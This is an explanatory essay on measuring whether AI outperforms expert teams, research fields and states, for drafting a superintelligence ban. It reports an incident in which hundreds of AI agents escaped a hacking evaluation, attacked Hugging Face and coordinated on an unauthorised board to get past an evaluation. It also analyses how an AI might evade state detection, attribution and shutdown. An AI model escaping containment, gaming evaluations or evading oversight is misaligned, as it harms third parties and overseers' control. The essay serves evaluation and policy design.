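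Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. Seventy percent of one algorithm's recommendations were valid, though an adjustment would have raised this above 90%. At 70%, about 90 of every 300 plans would be invalid, and a commander would still have to work out which ones. The speed is useful only if people or software can check the plans as fast as they arrive.

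In the third trial, held in autumn 2025, American, Canadian and British personnel took about 19 minutes to generate courses of action, and evaluators considered 48% of them viable and tactically valid. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports a figure of 97% for the best AI tool, which took less than a minute.

Six companies took part, and the 97% is the winner's result, so luck may have raised it. If all six tools were no better than the humans and evaluators scored 20 plans from each, the best of the six results would be about 62% on average by chance. Luck alone therefore can't explain 97%. But a fair comparison would set the best of the six AI tools against the best of several human teams, and the 48% is for the humans as a whole.

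Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, described other caveats to Breaking Defense for *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately set problems outside the humans' normal training, across air, land, sea, space and cyberspace, and gave them one hour. Most of the participants knew air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The real data are classified, so everyone worked with unfamiliar substitutes. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing, and the people tended to forget it under pressure. The winning company had cleaned up the spreadsheets and reworked the text so that its software could process them.

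The trial tested the AI under conditions close to its best and the humans under conditions close to their worst. That was sensible for the Air Force, which wanted to know whether the tools help under stress, but it makes the result weak evidence about how AI compares with a good planning staff. Testing that would require experienced joint planners with as much time to prepare the briefing as the software company had. Producing options is also only one of 13 steps that the programme counts in making an executable plan.

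### Forecasting against pooled experts

Forecasting offers better data, because anyone can check the answers and both sides can answer the same questions. Since 2024, the forecasting website Metaculus has run tournaments between AI bots and a team of professional human forecasters. In spring 2026 it compared ten professionals with the ten best of 173 bots on 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Each team's forecast was roughly the middle of its members' forecasts. A score of zero means the two teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the humans did better.

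| Tournament | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026). The professionals' lead of 0.26 points is tiny compared with the variation from question to question, so it could easily be chance.

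In the spring comparison, the professionals outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, which would happen less than one time in a hundred if the two teams were equally likely to win each question. But the bots' wins tended to be larger, and the teams' average scores were too close to show which was better. The AI would therefore have clearly lost under a statute that counted questions won, but not under one that compared average scores.

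Nine of the ten professionals individually finished above every bot in the spring, but only four did in the summer. Combining bots improved their score up to a point. In the spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professional team, while groups of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weaker bots then lowered the score, and in the summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Testing every available system as one team would therefore have underestimated what AI could do.

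The other main comparison is ForecastBench, which tests AI systems against superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median, and that one, from Cassi AI, ranked above it on questions from prediction markets. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has since relied on a statistical adjustment that it admits grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with superforecasters' past performance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute accepts its main point and planned to collect new human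 forecasts in autumn 2026.

The Metaculus results don't have this weakness, because the humans answered the same questions in the same months. Together, the two sources make it likely that AI now matches small pools of top forecasters on ordinary questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, goes a little further and writes that AI now equals or beats top human performance on these questions. The essay also lists what remains unsettled, starting with conditional forecasts, the kind planners need most, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

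The human "team" in the Metaculus tournaments was ten professionals whose forecasts Metaculus combined afterwards, so the result measures the benefit of averaging and leaves out any effect of discussion or division of labour. A real intelligence agency or research department might do better or worse than its members' median, and these tournaments can't show which.

### Simulated companies

No published test has pitted an AI against a working company, but researchers have built small simulated ones. *TheAgentCompany* (2024) simulates a software firm with its own systems for chat, file storage, code and project management. An AI agent works through 175 tasks in software engineering, project management, financial analysis and similar office jobs, sometimes asking for information from colleagues played by language models. Scoring software checks each stage of a task and gives partial credit for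 incomplete work. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) extends the same simulated firm with a much larger set of tools for agents.

In 2024 the agents were not close to automating every task, even though the tasks were well-defined administrative and coding work. AI has improved greatly since then, but a perfect score today would still not show that AI had matched a firm, because the test puts one agent in the position of one employee and does not include deciding what the company should sell or whom to hire.

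Someone could use such a simulation to test AI against an organisation. A human team would run the simulated company for a month, a population of AI agents would run an identical copy, and the inspectors would compare the results. The customers would be simulated too, so either side might win by exploiting quirks that real customers don't share. An AI that can play thousands of practice months would be much better at finding those quirks than a team of people seeing the simulation for the first time.

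*AppSci-Bench* is the recent test with human participants that comes closest to comparing AI with teams or firms. Two people attempted each task, with about four hours, a simulated business user they could question, and an AI coding assistant. The AI agent trailed the better of the two human attempts on most tasks, and on three it scored no higher than either. This is close to the result we would expect if the agent and the people were equally good, because an equally good agent with one attempt would trail the better of two human attempts about two-thirds of the time. Tasks that were hard for people also tended to be hard for the agent (a correlation of about 0.81).

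### What a proper contest would cost

Suppose a law says that an AI crosses the line when it beats expert teams more often than not. The AI's true win rate is 60%, and the inspectors want to tell this apart from an even contest. They accept a 5% risk of condemning an AI that is only equal to the teams, and want an 80% chance of catching one that really wins 60% of the time. The number of contests they need is about

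$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4}}{0.6 - 0.5}\right)^2 \approx 150$$

where 1.645 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and the 80%. If the inspectors also want to detect an AI that is worse than the teams, the number rises to about 194.

If a team of ten works for a month on each contest, 150 contests take 125 person-years. At 2,000 hours a year and the $120 an hour that Ord used for an engineer, the human side would cost $30 million. This cost depends strongly on how far ahead the AI is.

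| AI's true win rate | Contests needed | Person-years of human work |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | About 615 | About 510 |
| 60% | About 150 | About 125 |
| 70% | About 37 | About 31 |
| 80% | About 16 | About 13 |

This is fairly good news for anyone enforcing a ban on AI that *far* exceeds human ability, because a system that wins four contests in five can be identified quickly. Systems near the line are harder to judge, and their developers will gain most from an unclear result. If inspectors can run only 20 contests, the AI has to win 15 before they can rule out an even match. A system that truly wins 60% of the time would fall short of 15, and so be cleared, about seven times in eight. Metaculus likewise warns readers not to treat the lack of statistical significance in its own close result as a tie.

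Recording the size of each win, as well as who won, usually makes better use of expensive data. It also shows whether the AI has the minimum lead that a "far exceeds" clause requires. But a test may still need a large sample. The spring forecasting scores varied so much that confirming a true gap of 1.25 points would take about 1,300 questions instead of 99.

The independence of the contests also matters. Hiring 150 different teams of ten takes 1,500 experts in one speciality, and many specialities don't have that many. Hiring 15 teams for ten contests each is easier, but the result then depends on how good those 15 teams are. Inspectors could also collect the human work once and reuse it against every new AI, which saves most of the money. ForecastBench did this, and its human baseline began to go out of date immediately. Published human solutions can also end up in the next model's training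 data.

These figures are all for teams of ten. The smallest group in the Google DeepMind definition does 100,000 person-years of work on a single problem, so 150 contests against it would take 15 million person-years. To compare an AI with a research field, inspectors would have to use work the field has already done, such as its failed attempts at famous problems.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

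In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models when their agents escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. This put both companies in an unplanned contest with AI. On 26 August, OpenAI and two independent organisations published reports on the attack. Forlini (2026) describes them in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* and lists what OpenAI had still not disclosed.

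METR, one of the investigators, found that roughly 700 agents had directly attacked Hugging Face over six days. Earlier accounts had put the number at one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board to work out how to get past a common hacking evaluation.

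This is better evidence on some points than any of the organised tests, because the opponents were real firms with real security. Within a week, AI agents escaped one company's test environment and came into conflict with another company. Large numbers of them also coordinated, the point on which Karnofsky's argument was weakest, although it probably helped that they all faced much the same problem. The gap between "one or two" and 700 suggests that even when people know an incident has happened, the chance of detecting its scale ($d$ in the earlier calculation) can be low.

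The incident is much weaker evidence that AI outperforms firms. Neither company knew it was in a contest, so neither had its best people ready. An attacker needs to find only one weakness, while a defender has to cover them all. Human hackers regularly break into companies, so a successful break-in is not a sign of superintelligence. Nobody gave a human team the same starting position and six days, so there is no baseline for comparison. The agents also had a narrow goal, and were not trying to run Hugging Face, outcompete it or keep control of anything for a year.

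To learn how an AI compares with a firm's defences, an inspector would have to repeat the exercise with consent. Human specialists and AI agents would each attack the same copy of a company's systems, with equal time and access. The inspector would score hiding and resisting separately, as a test for loss of control requires.

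## Comparing AI with whole research fields through open problems

It isn't practical to hire a whole research field to compete with an AI, but the two can be compared on problems the field has tried and failed to solve. When many capable people want to solve a problem and it is still open decades later, the failure shows roughly how much the field's organised effort can achieve. An AI that solves the problem has outperformed the field on that task.

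Comparing AI with a whole research field through an open problem works best when the problem is famous, the field has tried hard to solve it, and other people can check the answer. Mathematics and theoretical computer science meet these conditions better than most subjects, and AI solved some of their best-known problems in 2026.

### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than $n$ pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any $\varepsilon > 0$ the number stays below $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ once $n$ is large enough. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by finding arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed positive number.

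*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model produced the mathematics in one shot. People then used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to improve the write-up, and Alon, Bloom and their seven colleagues checked and shortened the argument. One of them, Will Sawin, later found an explicit exponent, about 1.014, in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). The AI therefore made the discovery, and people did useful work on it afterwards.

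### Two assumptions about algorithms

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of $n$ add up to zero, and good methods need about $n^2$ steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, and the standard method, from 1962, needs about $n^3$ steps for $n$ points. Nobody found a method with a lower exponent for either problem, so computer scientists came to assume that none existed. For decades they used these two assumptions to argue that many other problems must also be slow to solve.

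In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams' *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* refuted both assumptions, lowering the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two computer scientists simplified and strengthened it.

If we ignore overheads, the new exponent saves less than 2% of the steps on a list of a billion numbers. The result has almost no practical value, but it matters because it overturns a belief on which a large part of the field relied. An open problem is either solved or not, so a drafter can't use one to measure the size of the AI's lead.

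### VP versus VNP

P versus NP, the most famous open question in computer science, is whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. In 1979 Leslie Valiant posed an algebraic version. The determinant of an $n \times n$ table of numbers is a sum of products with plus and minus signs, and a computer can calculate it quickly. The permanent is the same sum with only plus signs. Valiant conjectured that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of $n$.

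Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of the VP ≠ VNP conjecture on 23 November 2026. The proofs came about four hours apart and share some ideas but differ at key steps, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026). *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a research version of Anthropic's model Claude found the company's proof, wrote the 70-page paper and translated the argument into about 73,000 lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, while staff helped with the presentation.

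The proofs settle Valiant's yes-or-no question but leave open how many steps are needed. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives Anthropic's lower bound as $\exp(\Omega(\log^{4/3} n))$, which grows faster than any fixed power of $n$ but far more slowly than the roughly $2^n$ steps of the best known method. P versus NP is still open, and the Oxford computer scientist Varun Kanade thinks it needs new methods.

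### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how Claude tried to prove the hypothesis in August 2026 and failed, but raised the share of zeros known to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, neither humans nor AI had made progress on the hypothesis itself.

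By October AI had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, and human experts had worked through the proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis made with Claude.

Here the human contribution was larger. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge describes setting out to combine two ideas from a simplified setting and steering the work to the right analogous case. After that, Alpöge writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof therefore shows that one expert and an AI together outperformed the field. It is weaker evidence about the AI alone than the unit distance result, although Claude evidently did much of the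 hardest work.

### Elliptic curves

An elliptic curve is an equation such as $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$, and its rank measures how plentiful its solutions in fractions are. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32, according to Quanta Magazine's November article *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*. The searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006.

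Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and people did not reach 29 until 2024. The AI-assisted searches raised the record by three in a few months, while the field had taken 18 years to raise it by one. But the idea behind them was human, and nobody knows whether ranks have a limit. AI was well ahead of the field in the volume and speed of the search, but its ideas had not surpassed those of Elkies.

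### Counting the field's effort

To say how much human work an AI has beaten, we need the field's effort $E$ in person-years. If $N_y$ people worked on the problem in year $y$ and gave it a share $f_y$ of their time,

$$E = \sum_y N_y f_y$$

Nobody recorded either number, so any estimate has to start from guesses. The guesses below are invented to show the method.

| Problem | Years open | Low guess | High guess | $E$, person-years |
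|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | 80 | 5 people at 5% | 50 people at 20% | 20–800 |
| VP versus VNP | 47 | 10 people at 10% | 100 people at 30% | 47–1,410 |
| Riemann | 167 | 20 people at 10% | 500 people at 30% | 334–25,050 |

The ranges are wide because small disagreements about who counts as working on a problem multiply. Counting published papers instead would miss most failed attempts, because most are never made public. *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) presents a stalled attempt, mostly from 2015 to 2021, that was made public only because the AI result had revived interest in the problem.

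The number of years a problem has been open is also a misleading measure of the effort spent on it. If the number of people working on the unit distance problem grew by 3% a year, half of all the effort since 1946 came in the last 20 years.

It is also unclear whether to count work on tools. A large part of number theory grew up around the Riemann hypothesis, and including that work would raise the total far above the table's highest figure.

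Even the highest figure in the table is a quarter of the 100,000 person-years in the smallest version of the DeepMind definition. If the AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis interrupted the field at a random point in the effort it would eventually have needed, the chance that the field would have needed more than $T$ person-years in total is $E/T$, where $E$ is the effort already spent. For $T = 100{,}000$, that is 25% with the highest Riemann figure and 0.3% with the lowest. AI probably solves the easier open problems first, which lowers the chance. But if everyone in the field is stuck in the same way, adding more people like them may not help, which raises it. Either way, a solved problem is decent evidence that the AI outperformed the field at the effort the field actually spent, but weak evidence that it would outperform an ideal field that spends far more.

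Some open problems have received hardly any effort. *OpenAI Solved 10 Open Math Problems for $2,000* (Vidmar, 2026) reports that OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems in August 2026 at a total cost of about $2,000. Similarly, the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano said that an expert working for a few months could have obtained any one of the results his team got from Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. Each of those results therefore compares AI with one person, even though it was new to the whole field.

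The numbers for the AI's side are better. In September 2026 an OpenAI model proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. The Next Web reported that about 10,000 agents worked for about 88 hours. That is about 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 years of work at 2,000 hours a year, if an agent-hour is worth a human hour. OpenAI put the cost in the millions of dollars. The same number of hours from a human engineer would cost about $106 million at Ord's rate of $120 an hour.

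### Which problems get counted

The 2026 cases are the ones that made the news, so they overstate how often AI beats a field. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results at once, but Aaronson's description of the announcement in *Shtetl-Optimized* does not include how many problems its models had tried. People rarely report failures. One exception is *200 AI attempts at the Riemann Hypothesis. Zero proofs. Surprisingly interesting* (2026), which describes an AI agent that ran more than 200 research cycles over six months without proving anything.

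A list fixed in advance avoids much of this. Gómez-Serrano's team tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved on the best known solution in 23, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other eight. Another such list is the seven Millennium Prize problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. The mathematician Grigori Perelman solved one, and AI had a large part in the Riemann and Navier–Stokes results. The others, including P versus NP, were still wholly or partly open in late November 2026.

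The Riemann hypothesis is the hardest case to explain by selection. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of stopping AI development, points out that it was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. A week before the proof, forecasters on Metaculus expected a solution around 2035, although Mowshowitz notes that many of them don't keep their forecasts up to date.

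An AI's unreported failures matter less with open problems than in a staged contest. Mathematicians have failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis thousands of times, and nobody counts those failures against the field, so it seems fair not to count the AI's failures against it either. One correct proof shows that the AI, with the people and computers around it, could do something the field had not done. But unreported failures hide the AI's success rate on a typical problem, and a claim to outperform a field generally depends on that rate.

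Hearing that a problem can be solved also helps whoever tries it next. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes effort after its researchers heard rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, and it then tried its new model on the rest. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system of many agents that used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access and reached the central approach of the disproof of the unit distance conjecture after 15 rounds. Its developers already knew that the conjecture was false and that an AI could find out why.

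### Borrowed ideas and blind spots

AI systems learned their mathematics from the research fields they are now outperforming. Alpöge says the Riemann proof descends from an argument by Stepanov, who had settled a related question about other number systems. Vidmar reports that two mathematicians recognised their own uncited arguments in OpenAI's ten solutions. A Lean version of the unit distance proof in *Beyond the Library* (2026) assumes two older human theorems, one from work that Golod and Shafarevich published in 1964.

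But the 1964 theorem had been available to human mathematicians for more than 60 years, and nobody had used it to disprove the conjecture. So it is hard to blame the field's failure on missing tools. A DeepMind-style group limited to the knowledge of 2010 would also have had the theorem.

A more likely explanation is that people were looking in the wrong direction. Erdős had conjectured that the number of unit distances was small, and Senger, for example, was trying to prove that the known upper limit could be lowered. Much the same happened with matrix multiplication. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that many computer scientists were extremely confident that multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices needs only slightly more than $n^2$ steps. In November, OpenAI released a proof that the true exponent is 9/4.

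These cases are evidence of a shared blind spot more than of a limit on what so many people can do. That is hardly reassuring if the purpose of a ban is to prevent loss of control, because armies and regulators have shared blind spots too.

### Cheap checking

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines of Lean code, too long for any person to read. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof one day after its release. Volunteers confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people compiled it, and several independently written programs checked the proof itself.

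Few domains have results this easy to check. A new drug needs years of trials, and a military strategy may never get a fair test. Easy checking helps the judges, but it also helps the AI, because thousands of agents can try thousands of ideas and keep whatever passes. Yudkowsky argues that the same methods should work for anything people can definitely test, which he thinks includes making AI better at building AI. His argument is plausible for parts of AI research where a program can score the result in minutes, but much less convincing for experiments that take months on thousands of chips. It gives no reason to expect the same lead in diplomacy or law.

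Even within mathematics, a checked proof is only part of what a field produces. Mathematicians also choose questions, invent definitions and explain results to one another, and open problems don't test any of that. One of OpenAI's October results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

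### From one field to almost all domains

By the end of 2026, AI had outperformed the fields of mathematics and theoretical computer science at proving some of the theorems their researchers most wanted proved. If a law banned any AI that "outperforms a research field", prosecutors could reasonably argue that Anthropic and OpenAI had already broken it. Under a definition that requires superiority in virtually all domains, the same proofs would establish superiority in only one or two.

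Open problems can't settle most of the other entries. History, management and intelligence work have no agreed lists of problems that everyone has tried and failed to solve, and often no way to recognise a solution. A developer could then argue that its system has never beaten these fields, however capable the system was. The clause should treat a solved problem as evidence for its own domain only, and should not treat the absence of solved problems elsewhere as evidence that the AI is behind.

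The supply of problems is limited as well. Once a problem is solved, it can't be used to test the next system, and a new problem won't have decades of failed attempts behind it. Inspectors who want to use this method should choose their problems now and record how much work each has already had, while the people who did that work are still around to ask.

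## Estimating AI capability against states

Inspectors can't compare an AI with a state by testing it on problems the state has tried and failed to solve, because states don't publish lists of them. They can't safely stage a contest either. The AI would have to try to disable a real government, and if it succeeded, the test would have caused the harm that the ban is meant to prevent. If officials didn't use their full powers, or the inspectors restricted the AI, the result wouldn't show what would happen in an unrestricted contest.

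One contest would also not be enough. The law in the earlier example covers any AI with more than a 1% chance of staying out of control for a year. To be 95% confident that an AI is below that threshold, inspectors would have to watch it lose about 300 contests in a row, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. The state would improve its defences after each contest, so the AI would not face the same opponent every time. Containment can also fail, as it did in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents left a hacking evaluation and attacked Hugging Face.

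Security engineers and regulators have faced a similar problem for decades. Regulators can't wait for a real assault on a nuclear plant to learn whether its guards are good enough, so they describe an attacker in advance and judge whether the plant would withstand it. A ban on superintelligence can use the same methods, with the AI as the attacker and the state as the target.

### RAND's scale of attackers

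The American research organisation RAND (2024) sorted attackers into five "operational capacity" (OC) categories in a report on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same categories to the theft of research ideas. Each category describes an operation roughly as capable as a given group of people, or somewhat less capable. The last column below is a rough conversion that treats "several" as four or five and "years" as at least two.

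| Category | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | 0.02 |
| OC2, opportunistic professionals | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | 0.1 |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | 3–4 |
| OC4, standard operations of leading state agencies | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | 100 |
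| OC5, top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | 2,000 or more |

The two state categories also include resources that money and labour don't quickly provide, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. OC5 operations use infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades.

The table rates operations, not states. The most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, totaling at least 10,000 person-years of work, but only a handful of OC5 operations. An AI "as capable as a state" might therefore match one such operation or all of them combined, so a clause has to specify which.

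Even an OC5 operation needs little labour compared with the benchmarks discussed earlier. It takes 2,000 person-years, a fiftieth of the smallest research field in the Google DeepMind definition. The hypothetical developer whose AI does 30,000 person-years of work a year could supply the labour for 15 such operations each year. An AI would be more likely to run short of access, legal authority and people in the right places than of labour.

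Hacking skill is also only part of what the scale covers. The 2024 report lists 38 methods of attack, some of which involve bribery, extortion or physical entry. Participants in the later study's workshop consistently named human spying and careless employees as their top concerns. An AI that is excellent at finding software flaws but useless at everything else would be hard to place in any category.

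RAND developed the categories partly by interviewing 32 experts, who agreed much more closely about what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do than about OC4 and OC5. The scale is therefore least certain at the level where a threshold for states would have to be set.

### Common Criteria's points

Common Criteria is an international standard for certifying the security of products such as smart cards and operating systems. Its evaluation manual, *CEM:2022* (2022), scores an attack by adding up points for the time it takes, the attacker's expertise, inside knowledge of the product, access to it, and equipment. Up to 9 points is Basic, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more Beyond High.

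Suppose an expert needs six weeks to defeat a hypothetical product, using some specialised equipment, less than a day's access and information that the manufacturer shares only under a confidentiality agreement. The first column shows the points for this attack. The second shows the points if an AI does the work in a day. In the third, the AI also supplies the expertise, so the person in charge can be a layman.

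| Factor | Expert, six weeks | AI finishes in a day | AI also replaces the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Expertise | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Inside knowledge | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Access | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 21 (High) | 14 (Moderate) | 8 (Basic) |

The product still meets four of the standard's five levels of resistance with the first score but none with the last, although the product itself has not changed. Evaluators have noticed this problem. Slides from GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure devices, list AI agents as a new topic in experts' ratings of how much time an attack needs.

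The drop from 21 to 8 suggests a way to measure an AI against organised attackers. Inspectors could score a fixed set of attacks with and without the AI and report how many points it removes. But the scale stops being useful at about the level of state attackers. It gives 19 points for time to any attack that takes more than six months, however much longer, and 8 points for "multiple experts", however many there are. An attack that needed all the time and people of an OC4 operation would get 27 points from these two factors alone, and so would one that needed those of an OC5 operation. Both would be rated Beyond High, and their totals might not separate them. Evaluators also don't have to look for weaknesses that only such attackers could exploit.

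According to the manual, its point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. It also states that weaknesses that look hard to exploit individually may together deserve a lower rating, because one can make another easier to exploit. The same problem arises when inspectors combine separate tests of a state.

### The design basis threat

American nuclear plants must be able to withstand a "design basis threat", a standard attacker that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes in its regulations. Operators must defend against it "with high assurance" (NRC 2007). The version in force in July 2026, in the *Purpose and scope* section of the Code of Federal Regulations' rules on nuclear security, describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or die and may come in several groups through several entrances. They may have automatic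 weapons, explosives, vehicles and help from someone inside. The rule also includes vehicle bombs on land and water, an internal threat and a cyber attack.

The public rule doesn't specify the number of attackers. The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2005) explains that the specific details are in separate, nonpublic documents. The design basis threat has been in the regulations since 1979, and the NRC revises it when the threat environment changes.

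A ban on superintelligence could use the same structure the other way round and describe a "design basis state". The statute would publicly list the state's kinds of power, such as police, courts, network monitoring and the ability to cut off electricity. A restricted document would give the numbers, which officials could update without a new law. Everybody would then measure AIs against the same opponent, so whether a developer had broken the ban wouldn't depend on how good a particular police force was.

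Inspectors of an AI have to estimate how well a very capable attacker would do against one described defender. This is harder than the task of a nuclear operator, which only has to show that its defences hold against one described attacker. A fixed list of attacks also covers less of the inspectors' task, because the AI may think of attacks they haven't.

### Company thresholds

AI companies publish their own thresholds, and at least one has referred to state weapons programmes. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July no longer includes that wording, and none of its four thresholds uses a state programme as the comparison.

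The closest successor covers AI that lets a well-resourced team develop new chemical or biological weapons without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The policy's example of such a team is a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. Another threshold covers AI that can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams. States appear in this threshold as possible misusers of the AI. A developer whose AI reaches the threshold should argue that no users, even those backed by "top-tier states", become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

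In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concerns help to "low to medium resourced actors". Google mentions states in its discussion of hacking, where it expects that capable models might interest well-resourced ones. A model reaches the highest research threshold if it can automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at about the same cost.

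Most of these weapons thresholds measure uplift, meaning how much an AI adds to what a group could do without it. Uplift is easier to test than superiority, because the same people can try a task with and without the AI. But an AI can add a great deal to a weak weapons programme and still be much worse than a strong programme. The research thresholds compare AI with teams, and neither policy has a state benchmark that a drafter could copy.

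For its thresholds on new weapons and automated research, Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with level 4 on RAND's scale, which should stop most OC4 operations. Google also applies the scale to a model that tries to copy itself out of the company, and concedes that RAND's framework wasn't designed for this but is the most useful reference available. Google's use of the scale is a rough comparison between an AI and a state's hackers, since it assumes that defences good enough against one will be good enough against the other.

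OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in its forthcoming model Astra. OpenAI made the announcement without proof that Astra had reached that level. Nobody can prove that an AI would defeat a state before it does, so a state benchmark will probably also need to put the burden of proof on showing that an AI falls short.

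### Five functions and a test for each

Inspectors can't test an AI against a whole state, but they can test it against five functions that make up most of what a state must do to keep an AI under control. The state has to notice that something is wrong (detecting), find out which system is responsible and who runs it (attributing), agree on a lawful response (deciding), stop the system (disrupting) and restore whatever it damaged or took over (recovering). Each function has a proxy test, a safe exercise that resembles the real thing.

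| Function | Exercise | The state fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | The AI operates on some days, but not others, inside a sealed copy of an agency's network. The usual staff don't know which days. | Staff don't notice within the time limit, or raise the alarm as often on the empty days |
| Attributing | Analysts get records of incidents whose true causes the inspectors know, including AI systems, human attackers and ordinary faults | They name the wrong cause, or can't say who runs the system and where |
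| Deciding | Officials who hold the real powers work through a simulated crisis with incomplete information | They give no lawful order in time, or one that wouldn't help |
| Disrupting | Officials order the shutdown of a harmless program running on real computers in several places, some of them abroad | Enough of it keeps running after the deadline |
| Recovering | Staff rebuild a copy of an essential service after the AI has disrupted that copy | The service isn't back in time, or they can't show that it is trustworthy |

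The result of a detection test depends heavily on its time limit. According to RAND, most intrusions by the most persistent attackers, many of them states, go undiscovered for years. With a limit of a month, human spies would often go undetected too. The inspectors therefore need to run human teams through the same exercise to tell whether an AI went undetected because it was exceptional or because the agency was inattentive.

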